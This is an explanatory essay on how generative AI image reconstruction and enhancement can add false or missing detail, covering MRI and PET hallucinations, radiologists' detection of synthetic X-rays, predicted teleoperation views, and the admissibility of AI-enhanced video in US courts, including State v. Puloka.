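An international competition tested how well such networks preserve signs of disease. Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2020) report in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* that the organisers gave research teams 6,405 brain scans for developing their software and held back the complete versions of another 894. The organisers removed about three-quarters (the 4X track) or seven-eighths (the 8X track) of the recorded lines from those 894 scans and asked the teams to reconstruct the pictures. In a third track, Transfer, the teams had to reconstruct 4X scans from GE and Philips machines with software trained only on Siemens scans.

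The organisers first compared each reconstruction with the complete scan using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which averages the similarity in brightness, contrast and structure across many small areas. A perfect copy scores 1. The organisers then sent the three best entries in each track to six radiologists with 9 to 16 years of experience.

The radiologists saw six cases per track, including tumours, strokes and the aftermath of surgery. They had the complete scan as a reference and ranked the three entries by how well each showed the disease, without knowing which team had made each one. They also scored artefacts and sharpness from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), where a 3 meant that the problem would affect diagnosis.

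| Track | Team | SSIM | Average rank | Artefacts | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4X | AIRS Medical | 0.964 | 1.36 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 4X | Neurospin | 0.959 | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| 4X | ATB | 0.960 | 2.22 | 1.75 | 1.97 |
| 8X | AIRS Medical | 0.952 | 1.28 | 1.67 | 1.89 |
| 8X | Neurospin | 0.942 | 2.25 | 1.86 | 2.72 |
| 8X | ATB | 0.944 | 2.28 | 1.92 | 2.56 |
| Transfer | AIRS Medical | 0.940 | 1.11 | 1.42 | 1.83 |
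| Transfer | MRRecon | 0.930 | 1.97 | 1.61 | 2.41 |
| Transfer | ResoNNance | 0.913 | 2.78 | 3.08 | 2.86 |

The entry with the highest SSIM score also received the radiologists' best rating in 16 of the 18 cases, but SSIM was much worse at showing whether an image was good enough to use. The three 8X entries scored only 0.012 to 0.017 below the same teams' 4X entries, yet several radiologists said that none of the 8X images would be acceptable. Several said the same about the Transfer track.

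Muckley and colleagues report that reconstructions with invented or altered anatomy also had high SSIM scores. One 4X reconstruction contained a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. An 8X reconstruction had a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid, and it blurred the edges of a tumour. A third showed a false vessel or sulcus, one of the grooves in the brain's surface. In some cases, the software made an abnormality look like normal anatomy.

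These structures, like the person that Nano Banana 2 added to a photograph, are too small to change an average over the whole picture much. Suppose a false vessel covers 0.5% of a picture and lowers the score in that area from 0.96 to 0.30. The overall score falls by 0.0033, less than the gap between first and second place in the 4X track. Another team in the challenge lost about 0.3, almost a hundred times as much, because its software made the empty air around the head nearly black, a change no radiologist would care about.

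The challenge doesn't show how often hallucinations occur, because the radiologists examined only a few selected cases and nobody counted false structures across all 894 scans. The radiologists also had the complete scan beside each reconstruction. A hospital that has made only a faster scan has no complete one for comparison, so the false vessel would be harder to recognise. The software is now six years old, and newer programs may make fewer such errors.

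### What counts as a hallucination

The DREAM report, by Xia and colleagues, proposes limiting the word "hallucination" in nuclear medicine, the field that includes PET, to abnormalities or artefacts that AI adds and that look realistic but are false. It uses "illusion" for the omission of a real lesion and "delusion" for large, implausible errors such as an extra organ.

In one of the report's examples, software that removed noise from PET scans added false lesions. A similar program produced false-positive results in heart scans made with single-photon emission computed tomography (SPECT), which also uses a radioactive tracer. Another network converted MRI scans into artificial PET scans, one of which showed too much glucose uptake in a part of the brain that doctors examine for signs of Alzheimer's disease. Xia and colleagues warn that this error could lead to a misdiagnosis. They also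 doubt that an organ's anatomy can be used to predict how it is working, because function can change before any damage is visible.

One of the SPECT examples shows how hard it is to separate additions from omissions. While correcting for radiation absorbed by the body, the software overestimated the amount of tracer. In a heart scan, a patch with too little tracer can indicate poor blood flow, so adding signal can hide the problem. The report presents this false negative as a hallucination, although its definition excludes cases where software replaces an abnormal region with a normal one. A program that deleted lesions could get a perfect score on a test that counted only additions.

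In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), five researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), define a hallucination more broadly as any plausible error. The error may be "impactful" or "benign" for the task. An invented blood vessel might not matter to someone measuring a tumour elsewhere but could mislead a surgeon planning a route to the tumour. This definition suits hospitals better because it also covers a lesion missing from a scan that still looks plausible. But plausibility depends on the viewer, so a specialist and a trainee could count different numbers of hallucinations in the same scan.

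Granstedt and colleagues use computed tomography (CT), which builds pictures from X-rays, to illustrate the problem. Software enlarged a reduced-size scan and added two loops of bowel and some features that looked like plaque. A viewer could spot these additions only by comparing the image with a scan reconstructed from complete measurements. By contrast, a scan made from too few angles had obvious streaks, which a radiologist could recognise and trace to the machine.

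Granstedt and colleagues conclude that AI could lead to worse results for patients even if it made fewer serious errors. Suppose a conventional method makes ten serious errors in 1,000 scans and radiologists catch nine of them. An AI method makes only four, but they look so natural that radiologists catch only one. Three errors would then reach patients instead of one. The researchers don't measure these rates, so they haven't shown that any particular product carries this risk. They do cite a 2024 clinical report in which AI reconstruction inserted a false cartilage defect into an MRI scan of a joint.

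### Radiologists and synthetic chest X-rays

Plausible errors in generated anatomy would matter less if experts could recognise it on sight. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four radiologists, with between 4 and 20 years of experience, could recognise X-rays generated entirely by OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and a Gemini image model. They judged 320 real X-rays and 1,280 synthetic ones, all supposed to show one of four conditions, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung.

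The researchers made half of the synthetic X-rays from written descriptions alone. For the other half, they also gave the model a normal X-ray from a different person of the same sex and similar age, and asked it to add the disease. The second kind resembles an extrapolated image because the model worked from a real X-ray.

Overall, the radiologists recognised 45% of the synthetic X-rays and correctly accepted 92.4% of the real ones. They recognised 56.1% of the synthetic images made from text, but only 34.0% of those based on a real chest. They also often disagreed about which images in the second group were synthetic, with an agreement score of 0.13, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers later put missed images beside the corresponding real ones, the radiologists recognised more of the synthetic images.

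The radiologists seem to have assumed that an X-ray was real unless something looked wrong. They called about 38% of the images synthetic, although 80% were. That assumption is sensible in a hospital, where almost every X-ray comes from a scanner, but it would offer little protection if someone put a fake one in a patient's file.

These results don't measure diagnostic harm, because the researchers told the radiologists which disease each image was supposed to show and asked only where the image came from. A radiologist could mistake a synthetic X-ray for a real one and still describe the pneumonia in it correctly. For a patient to be harmed, the image would have to enter their record, show something untrue about their chest, and affect their treatment.

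Recognising that AI was used would not necessarily prevent harm either. A doctor at the Luxembourg hospital may know that software has processed every PET scan on the screen, but can't tell from that which bright spot is false.

### Effects on diagnosis and current rules

To measure the harm or benefit of AI reconstruction, researchers could ask radiologists to diagnose the same patients from conventional and AI-reconstructed scans, then compare the diagnoses with biopsies or later examinations. They would need to count real lesions visible only in the AI-reconstructed scans, as well as lesions that the reconstruction removed or falsely added.

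An interchangeability study comes closer to this than SSIM does. It tests whether radiologists would disagree more than usual if some of them read one kind of scan and some the other. Muckley and colleagues cite earlier work that validated fourfold AI reconstruction of knee scans this way. That is good evidence that a patient could spend less time in the scanner for a knee scan without a measurable change in what radiologists report. It doesn't extend to the brain, to eightfold acceleration or to a different manufacturer's scanner. In the Transfer track, many of the teams' models performed poorly on GE scans because the machines saved their data slightly differently.

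According to Xia and colleagues, the FDA has already cleared at least two of these products for clinical use, SubtlePET and GE HealthCare's Precision DL. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices covers development, testing and monitoring after sale, and recommends several measures of accuracy, but does not use the word "hallucination". The FDA can require studies after a product goes on sale and collects reports of harm. But Xia and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that nobody was required to monitor the software's performance continuously in radiology practice. The American College of Radiology has started a voluntary programme, Assess-AI, to help fill that gap.

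The draft does not mention hallucinations by name, and a draft does not bind manufacturers. Alshahrani and Behzad (2026) are therefore too optimistic in *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* when they read it, together with the FDA's final December 2024 guidance on planned changes to AI products, as requiring manufacturers to manage hallucinations on a continuing basis. A general duty to monitor errors would cover hallucinations in principle. Reports of harm would still miss many of them, because someone has to notice an error before reporting it, and a deleted lesion leaves nothing on the screen to raise suspicion.

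### Wider views and predicted frames for remote operators

People who drive robots or vehicles remotely also depend on a picture they cannot check directly. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tele-Traversability* that such operators learn about the terrain only through the robot's feedback, which is often incomplete and late. The operators still have to decide whether the robot can safely cross the ground ahead.

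FoV-Net and the NeRF-based outpainting method use generated imagery to extend a narrow view to the sides, which could help an operator judge a turn or find a doorway without another camera. Predictive display deals with the delay by showing an estimate of the camera's current view.

If a camera sends 15 frames a second and each takes 200 milliseconds to arrive, the latest picture is three frames old, and a car travelling at 50 km/h has moved 2.8 metres since the camera took it. A predictive display uses recent frames to generate the next several and shows the third. If the delay grows to five frames, it shows the fifth.

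Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation*, tested whether five publicly available video models could predict upcoming video frames for remote operation. They gave each model one or nine frames from a driving simulator and asked for the next eight, which cover 533 milliseconds. A model that took longer than that to generate them would fall behind the vehicle.

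None of the models combined low error, control of that error from frame to frame, and sufficient speed. Larger models and higher resolution did not reliably help. At low resolution, Stable Video Diffusion drifted towards a generic scene, so an operator would have seen a typical road instead of the one ahead. The researchers had not trained the models for driving and used picture sizes the models were not designed for, so a specialised system could do better. They did not test human operators.

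Khalil and Kwon's measure of error is also a poor guide to safety. They averaged the difference between predicted and true pixels, so a model could erase a distant pedestrian and barely change its score. They acknowledge that the measure is coarse and suggest that later tests check whether the predicted road and lanes are in the right place.

Most predictive displays for vehicles use a more cautious design, drawing the vehicle's expected path or the free space around it over the delayed video. The operator can then tell the estimate from the camera image, which is not possible with a fully generated frame.

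### A clear path where a pallet stands

A generated view could cause an accident even if each step leading to it seems reasonable. Suppose an operator is steering a robot through a warehouse. The robot's camera shows only the aisle ahead, and software extends the picture on both sides. A pallet stands in a side aisle to the right, just outside the recorded frame, but the software draws bare floor there because side aisles in its training pictures were usually empty. The operator wants to turn right, sees a clear path, and begins the turn without first pointing the camera that way.

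The robot's distance sensor then detects the pallet, and the robot stops and displays a warning. Feng and colleagues note that operators may override a robot's warnings on the basis of experience. If the sensor has given false alarms before, this operator may treat the clear floor in the picture as evidence of another one. The operator overrides the warning, even though the AI generated the clear floor and only the sensor has measured that part of the aisle.

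As the robot turns, the pallet enters the camera's real field of view. If the video and the operator's command together take half a second to arrive, and the operator takes another second to react, a robot moving at one metre per second covers 1.5 metres before it starts to brake. It will hit a pallet that first appears 1.2 metres away.

The operator would probably have turned the camera first if the margin had been black instead of filled with generated floor. An uncertainty map like FoV-Net's might have had the same effect if it marked the side aisle as unseen. The software could also prevent anyone from overriding the distance sensor based on a generated area. In Yeh and Wickens's flight simulation, realistic terrain made pilots rely more on dependable cues. Operators might therefore trust a realistic margin more than a rough one, though the study did not test AI-generated terrain.

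Predicted frames carry a different risk because they may hide the limits of what the operator can see. If someone steps out from behind a parked van during the delay, the frames that have arrived can't show them, so both the delayed video and the prediction show an empty road. An operator who knows the video is old has a reason to slow down near the van, but may not recognize that reason if the predicted frames are presented as the current view.

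This accident is hypothetical. FoV-Net, the outpainting method and the five video models are prototypes, and the evidence for them comes from comparing generated pictures with real or simulated ones. That evidence doesn't show whether any remote operator uses such views in regular service, whether the views improve driving, or whether one has ever caused a collision.

### Satellite and reconnaissance images

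Armed forces have used aerial photographs to locate troops and defences since the First World War, so a false detail in one could affect a decision to attack. In *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025), written for the Swiss government's Cyber-Defence Campus, Meier expects generative AI to have a large effect on propaganda. But he thinks its effect on images from military sensors will probably be limited to producing artificial training pictures, for instance to teach a program to find aircraft in satellite images.

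That is a forecast, and it doesn't show how often analysts already enhance satellite images or act on the results. Meier also warns that someone could spread synthetic satellite images to deceive an enemy. He reports a documented case from the Hawaii wildfires of August 2023, in which accounts aligned with the Chinese Communist Party shared AI-generated pictures of burning roads and houses to support a conspiracy theory about an American "weather weapon". Those pictures were propaganda, and they don't show that a rescue service relied on an enhanced image.

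A rescue service that relied on AI-enlarged satellite images could run into the problem in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, where coarse satellite images showed that houses existed but not what condition they were in. If a planner enlarged such an image after an earthquake, software trained mostly on pictures of intact roofs would tend to draw intact roofs over the ruins. The enlarged image might still help the planner estimate where people live. To decide which street needs rescuers first, the planner would need a drone flight or a satellite with a sharper camera.

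## Whether an enhanced image can be evidence in court

Nobody can photograph a past crime again, so if the only recording is blurred, a lawyer may want to show the jury an enhanced copy. One argument against allowing this comes from information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing can reveal about another.

### The argument that enhancement adds no evidence

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

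1. An enhanced picture depends only on the recording, the model's prior and chance.
2. The prior comes from other pictures, so neither the prior nor chance depends on what happened in this scene.
3. Processing of this kind cannot increase the information that a recording carries about the scene.
4. Therefore, detail that the software adds is no evidence about the scene beyond the recording itself.

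The third premise is a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let *X* be the fact in dispute, such as the last character on a number plate, *Y* the recording and *Z* the enhanced picture. If *X* can affect *Z* only by way of *Y*, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The quantity I(X; Y), called mutual information, is the average amount by which seeing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. Its unit is the bit, which is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. A jury would normally have both the recording and the enhanced copy, and for that situation the same premises give

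P(X | Y, Z) = P(X | Y)

Someone who has already drawn the right conclusions from the original recording should not change their mind after seeing the enhanced copy.

Suppose a blurred character is equally likely to be an 8 or a 3, and the blur resembles the true character 80% of the time. A program matches those odds by randomly drawing a sharp version of the character the blur resembles 80% of the time and of the other character 20% of the time. The sharp character is then right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of the time, and it carries 0.10 bits of information about the true character, compared with 0.28 bits in the blur. A program that always drew the likelier character would be right 80% of the time, but no more often than that. If the blur resembles a 3 and the program draws an 8, a juror who sees both pictures should still think a 3 is 80% likely.

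### What survives three objections

The theorem assumes a reader who extracts all the information in a recording, which people don't do. If the letters on a dark plate have a brightness of 12 and the background 10, on a scale from 0 to 255, few viewers will see them. Stretching the contrast makes the letters readable without adding information. A trained model might do the same for a blur that people or recognition systems cannot interpret. *Generative AI as Courtroom Evidence* (Feigenson and Carney, 2025), a guide for trial lawyers, suggests using generative AI to make blurry images more legible.

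This is a good reason to allow some enhancement, but only as an aid to reading the recording. A viewer who has seen the stretched letters can then find their faint strokes in the original, but the smudge behind a generated 8 would also fit a 3, so the viewer can't confirm the 8. The side offering the picture should therefore have to show that people read similar recordings more accurately with the enhanced copy than without it.

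A prior also contains real knowledge. If no plate in a region ends in the letter O, a program that never draws an O in that position is using a true fact, which would be informative to a juror who didn't know it. But a finished picture merges this general knowledge with the recording, so a juror can count the same knowledge twice. Suppose a blurred object in someone's hand is equally consistent with a phone and a gun. A juror who thinks phones are nine times as common will reasonably be 90% sure that it is a phone. Software that has learned the same ratio will probably draw a phone. If the juror then treats the sharp phone as new evidence, also worth nine to one, they will reach odds of 81 to 1, or almost 99%, although the recording favours neither object.

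The model may also have learned from everyday photographs, in which guns are rarer than at shootings. General facts can be legitimate evidence, but an expert should state them as statistics and cite their source. The other side can then dispute whether they apply, which is difficult when they appear only as the shape of an object in the enhanced image.

The last objection is that software can use other images of the same scene. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second contains 300 frames, and combining them can reveal a detail that no single frame shows. Here the first premise is false if "the recording" means one frame. The limit becomes the information in all the frames together:

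I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y₁, Y₂, …, Y₃₀₀)

An enhanced frame can show more than the original frame if the added detail comes from other frames, which is why averaging several security-camera images of a face is useful. This does not justify trusting details that a program fills in from its training data. A program can add both kinds of detail at once without showing which came from the other frames.

*When AI Invents the Pixels*, Resch's column for defence lawyers, cites a related 2024 theorem that a restoration program with perfect realism must have at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem. The random draws in the example with the 80% blur show a similar doubling. On the pixels where an 8 has ink (value 1) and a 3 has none (value 0), their average squared error is 0.32, compared with 0.16 for a program that averages the two possible characters. Resch takes the theorem to mean that pictures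 necessarily become less certain as they become more realistic, but that is true only for programs already at the theoretical limit.

### State v. Puloka

The best-known ruling on an AI-enhanced video came from a murder case in Washington State, where the defence wanted to use the video. Joshua Puloka was accused of shooting five people, three of them fatally, outside a Seattle bar in 2021. According to Quimbee's *State v. Puloka*, he argued that he had tried to calm the situation, fired in self-defence, and killed his opponent and two bystanders unintentionally. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone, and the court had already admitted the unaltered video.

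The defence's expert, a videographer and filmmaker, thought the footage was blurred, blocky and low in resolution. He processed it with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program, and then with Adobe Premiere Pro. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* reports that he said the Topaz program had increased the resolution, sharpness and definition and smoothed the edges. He admitted that he didn't know what videos the developers had trained the model on, or whether it used generative AI.

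The state's expert, a certified forensic video analyst, testified that the enhanced version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original. He said that the program had added and removed information and altered shapes and colours, which made an accepted forensic analysis impossible. According to Resch, the expert also contrasted the program's method with fixed-formula enlargement, which another analyst can document and repeat.

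The pixel count is weaker evidence of invention than the testimony about altered shapes. If a picture has sixteen times as many pixels as the original, software calculated at least fifteen of every sixteen, but the same is true of an enlargement made with one of the accepted formulas. Unlike a formula, a trained model also draws on other people's videos, so the more important question is whether it changed the shapes in the picture.

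Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the defence's enhanced video on 29 March 2024. Washington courts apply the *Frye* standard, under which the side offering a new scientific technique must show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains that the judge took this community to be forensic video analysts. He found that they had not peer-reviewed the program, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. Its popularity among filmmakers therefore did not meet the standard.

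The judge also found that the video failed Rule 702 of the state's rules of evidence, which requires expert evidence to be reliable and helpful to the jury. He further relied on Rule 403, which lets a court exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. He wrote that the enhanced video "does not show with integrity what actually happened" but shows what the model "thinks" should appear. SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024) reports his concern about "a muddling of eyewitness testimony" and a long trial within the trial about the software.

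These reasons overlap with the information-theory argument but don't depend on it. A program can be reproducible and still wrong. If its developers removed all randomness, every analyst who ran it on the same smudge would get the same false 8. Reproducibility lets the other side examine what the program did, but showing that the program is accurate requires tests on recordings where the truth is known. The defence in *Puloka* offered neither a repeatable method nor such tests, so the judge did not have to decide whether a well-tested model could qualify.

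Despite the exclusion, the jury saw the original phone video along with other evidence. It convicted Puloka in May 2024, and he was sentenced to life without parole. Resch reports in a second column, *Digital Parallel Construction*, that Topaz Labs itself advised in a March 2024 forum post against any forensic or legal use of its video program.

### Later decisions and an earlier one from Florida

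*Puloka* is a trial-court decision, so other courts don't have to follow it. *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence* (Newman, 2024) reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported the result but expected courts to accept similar technology as it improves. When Resch wrote his column for a January 2026 issue, no published US decision had approved generative enhancement of video as trial evidence. A single news search found no later ruling on an enhanced image in any country, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since many trial rulings are never published or reported in the news.

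An enhanced recording can also reach a jury without any ruling on the enhancement. *Video's Day in Court*, a November 2025 report from the Visual Evidence Lab at the University of Colorado Boulder, describes a 2023 Florida case in which an AI-enhanced recording played a key role in a conviction. No one at the trial invoked *Frye* or *Daubert*. *Daubert* is the more flexible test, used by federal courts and many states, and it covers testing, peer review, error rates and standards as well as acceptance. The report doesn't specify whether the software enhanced the picture or the sound. The case therefore isn't a precedent for accepting generated visual detail.

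Two state supreme courts have since ruled on whether unenhanced videos were authentic. In Iowa, a woman recognised her bedroom, her clothing and a tattoo on the defendant's hand in a video of sexual abuse. The court accepted her testimony as enough to authenticate the video, although police never found the device that made it (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*). The defendant had raised the general possibility of deepfakes but offered no evidence that the video had been manipulated.

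Having a witness authenticate a video works better against a complete fabrication than against an enhancement. A witness who recognises the room can confirm that the video shows the right place, but that doesn't show that software has drawn a blurred tattoo correctly. The witness might even recognise the tattoo more confidently because it looks sharper.

New York's highest court was stricter in February 2026, when it voted four to three to exclude recordings from a home camera because a county had not adequately authenticated them. According to Mondaq's *New York Court Of Appeals Gives Lawyers Powerful Arguments*, one way to meet the court's standard is testimony that a video "truly and accurately represents what was before the camera". An expert could hardly say that of a face with a generated chin, but might say it of a version with only the brightness changed.

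An Arizona case shows that a synthetic video can influence a judge who knows what it is. The sister of Christopher Pelkey, who had been killed in a road-rage incident, used AI to create a video of him speaking at the sentencing. *Court Orders Man to Be Resentenced After Judge Was Affected by AI* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that an appeals court ordered a new sentencing hearing because the video had improperly influenced the judge. Since everyone knew Pelkey was dead, the problem was the video's emotional effect rather than overtrust in recorded detail. The case still suggests that disclosing the use of AI may not be enough to prevent a realistic image from influencing a court.

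### Enhanced faces in database searches

Police may want an enhanced face long before a trial, to search a database for possible suspects. NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing*, the January 2026 reference document mentioned earlier, addresses this use. It has no named author, but the facial and iris subcommittee of OSAC, a forensic-standards organisation that NIST administers, probably produced it, since it draws on OSAC standards and its subject falls within the subcommittee's work. The subcommittee's members come from police forces, government agencies, universities and companies.

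The document, written for people who use face-recognition systems, describes the risks of generative tools and recommends ways to limit them. It does not address what a jury may see, and it is not a binding standard. According to NIST's *Facial & Iris Identification Subcommittee*, OSAC endorses only its technical guidance documents and the standards on its registry, and the registry entries listed there do not include this document.

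The document allows investigators to search with a generated image, using "extreme caution", because it may bring the right person onto the list of candidates. But they must compare each candidate with the original image when deciding whether there is a possible match. The document warns that a tool may introduce features the person doesn't have, change their apparent age or race, and give strangers high scores. In one of its examples, a search with the original security-camera image returned the right person's mugshot with a low score, while a search with the sharpened version did not return it.

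The rule that candidates should be compared with the original image follows from the information-theory argument, because it keeps added detail out of the decision about a match. But the original is not a fully independent check on a list of candidates found using the enhanced image. If the sharpened face is consistent with the blurred original, people who resemble that face will also tend to fit the original. An examiner can reject a candidate whose visible features conflict with the original, but when the original shows few features, many wrong candidates will pass.

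### A lead and a piece of evidence

The difference between searching and deciding reflects a wider one between an investigative lead and trial evidence. Police use a lead to decide where to look next, while evidence is supposed to help a court judge how likely a disputed fact is. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Facial Recognition FRS Privacy Policy* treats every face-recognition result as a lead and never as a positive identification, so police have to establish any connection to the crime by other means.

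An enhanced image of a number plate can be a useful lead even when it is too unreliable to be proof. If the reading has a 30% chance of being right, it still justifies an hour spent looking up the car. Suppose the registered car also matches a witness's independent description of a blue car with a particular dent, which fits one car in 500. If the right car would certainly match, the odds that the reading is right rise from 3:7 to about 214:1, a probability of more than 99%. Almost all of the strength of the case then comes from the witness.

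That calculation assumes that police checked one plate. If the software produced fifty possible plates and police checked them all, there would be nearly a 10% chance that at least one wrong car would match by coincidence. A court that hears only about the matching car would overestimate the strength of the evidence. The defence therefore needs to know how many versions the software made and how many leads police followed, even if no one shows an enhanced image at trial.

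The lead may also be the legal basis for a search. If an officer applies for a warrant based on the plate, the judge has to assess how reliable the reading is. An officer who believes that the software "clarified" the plate may describe the reading as something he saw in the video, and the judge will then have no reason to ask about a 30% chance.

### Enhancement the defence never hears about

Resch calls the deliberate version of this problem digital parallel construction. Parallel construction means that police leave the real lead out of their official account and begin the account at a later step, such as a traffic stop they arranged because of a secret tip. In his example, an investigator uses AI to make a blurred license plate readable, finds the car and then writes that an officer saw the number. The evidence at trial is what police found in the car, and the record doesn't mention the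 enhanced image.

His example is hypothetical, and the column documents no case in which police hid a generative enhancement. Its main real case is Nijeer Parks, whom police arrested in 2019 over an incident at a hotel in a New Jersey town he says he had never visited. The charges were eventually dismissed. Parks's arrest, like the one in Florida, followed a false face-recognition match, and neither is a known case of enhancement. Undisclosed enhancement is difficult to count, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it is rare.

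A defendant in the United States who discovers such a step can challenge the warrant under *Franks v. Delaware*. The defence must show that the officer deliberately or recklessly included a falsehood in the sworn statement, and many courts also accept a serious omission. The judge then removes the false statement, adds what the officer left out and considers whether the corrected version still justifies the search. The judge might uphold the warrant if the statement also described a reliable witness who named the car's owner. If the plate was the only link to the owner, the judge might invalidate the warrant and could exclude what police found.

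An honest mistake would not meet that test. An officer who believes the software only sharpens images hasn't lied, though a court could still find him reckless. He might also answer "no" if a lawyer asked whether he had used AI. Resch advises lawyers to ask instead for every processing step, the software version, the settings and the discarded outputs. The discarded outputs would be especially useful when the image shows a face, because ChatGPT's 100 attempts to unmask one senator varied so much.

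Prosecutors can try to avoid a dispute about reliability by presenting an enhanced image as a copy of the original. Federal rules generally allow a duplicate if it "accurately reproduces the original". Resch argues that a generatively enlarged video is a reconstruction and so does not meet this definition. His argument seems right where the software has changed what the picture shows, and the defence can make it without having to exclude the original. Calling the picture an illustration would not solve the problem either, because an illustration must also be fair and accurate.

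### The Colorado recommendations

*Video's Day in Court* came out of an April 2025 workshop of judges, lawyers, psychologists, forensic experts and journalists. It sets out four priorities: a system for storing and finding video evidence, training for judges, instructions for jurors, and safeguards for AI-generated and AI-enhanced evidence. The storage system matters here because the United States has no readily available database of the videos shown in its courts. A judge ruling on an enhanced video can read *Puloka*, but would struggle to compare the video with those in other cases.

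The most useful proposal for enhanced images is better notice and disclosure. The other side needs time and money to hire an expert. Visual Evidence Lab suggests that judges use standing orders to deal with parties who fail to disclose. It also recommends that state bar associations explain how lawyers' ethical duties apply to offering AI-enhanced evidence and to accusing an opponent of using it. The report does not specify which kinds of enhancement courts should allow.

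Disclosure could also reduce an inequality that the lab's director, Sandra Ristovska, describes in University of Colorado Boulder's *Deepfakes and AI in the courtroom*. Only some parties can afford enhancement, and only some judges allow it. An enhanced video would give a wealthy party an advantage if it were accurate, and a larger, unfair one if it were false and the opponent couldn't afford to show why.

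The case for instructing jurors rests on research with ordinary video. The report cites experiments in which slow motion made an action seem more deliberate, and in which people judged an officer's behaviour differently when they watched body-camera rather than dashboard-camera footage of the same incident. In another, the camera's position during a filmed confession affected whether people judged the confession voluntary and the suspect guilty. Since presentation changed people's judgements even when the footage was real, a sharper copy might change them too. The experiments don't establish how large that effect would be, or whether jurors would discount detail they knew a model had generated.

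Jury instructions may not correct overtrust, and those for video and eyewitness evidence have had mixed results. They could also make jurors too sceptical. In Law Week Colorado's *AI adds complexity to challenges with video evidence*, Ristovska warns that talk of manipulation may lead people to discount real video. A juror told only that "AI can invent details" cannot tell which details to doubt. A judge could be more specific by telling jurors, for example, that the court admitted an image to show a car's position and that the number plate in it is a reconstruction.

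### Proposed Federal Rule 707

Federal courts in the United States have considered a new rule for machine-generated evidence. Proposed Rule 707, as quoted by Law360, would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to such evidence when a party offers it "without an expert witness". Rule 702 requires expert evidence to help the court, rest on sufficient facts and apply reliable methods in a reliable way. The new rule is meant to stop parties from avoiding those requirements by submitting a computer's output without an expert. It would exempt basic scientific instruments.

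The *Video's Day in Court* report describes the rule as covering AI-enhanced as well as AI-generated evidence, but the condition about experts narrows its scope. The rule would not have affected a case like *Puloka*, even in a federal court, because an expert presented the video and Rule 702 would have applied directly. It might apply if a detective with no expertise in image processing brought a sharpened still to court. The parties could then argue over whether the still was a machine's opinion or a photograph.

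The proposal has stalled. An advisory committee approved it for public comment in May 2025, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee responsible for all federal court rules declined to recommend action in June 2026 and sent the proposal back for further study, along with separate work on deepfakes. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported in late August that a small conference on the draft was planned for the autumn.

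Critics disagree about what is wrong with the rule. The American Bar Association considers it redundant, and the Justice Department also argued that Rule 702 already covers AI-generated evidence. Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) objected that judges would have to adapt requirements written for human experts to models and algorithms, and asked the committee to write standards for machines instead. For enhanced images, such a standard could require error rates measured on recordings like the one in the case. A federal judge ruling on a sharpened image of a face can already ask for those error rates under Rule 702, if someone has told the court that the image was sharpened.
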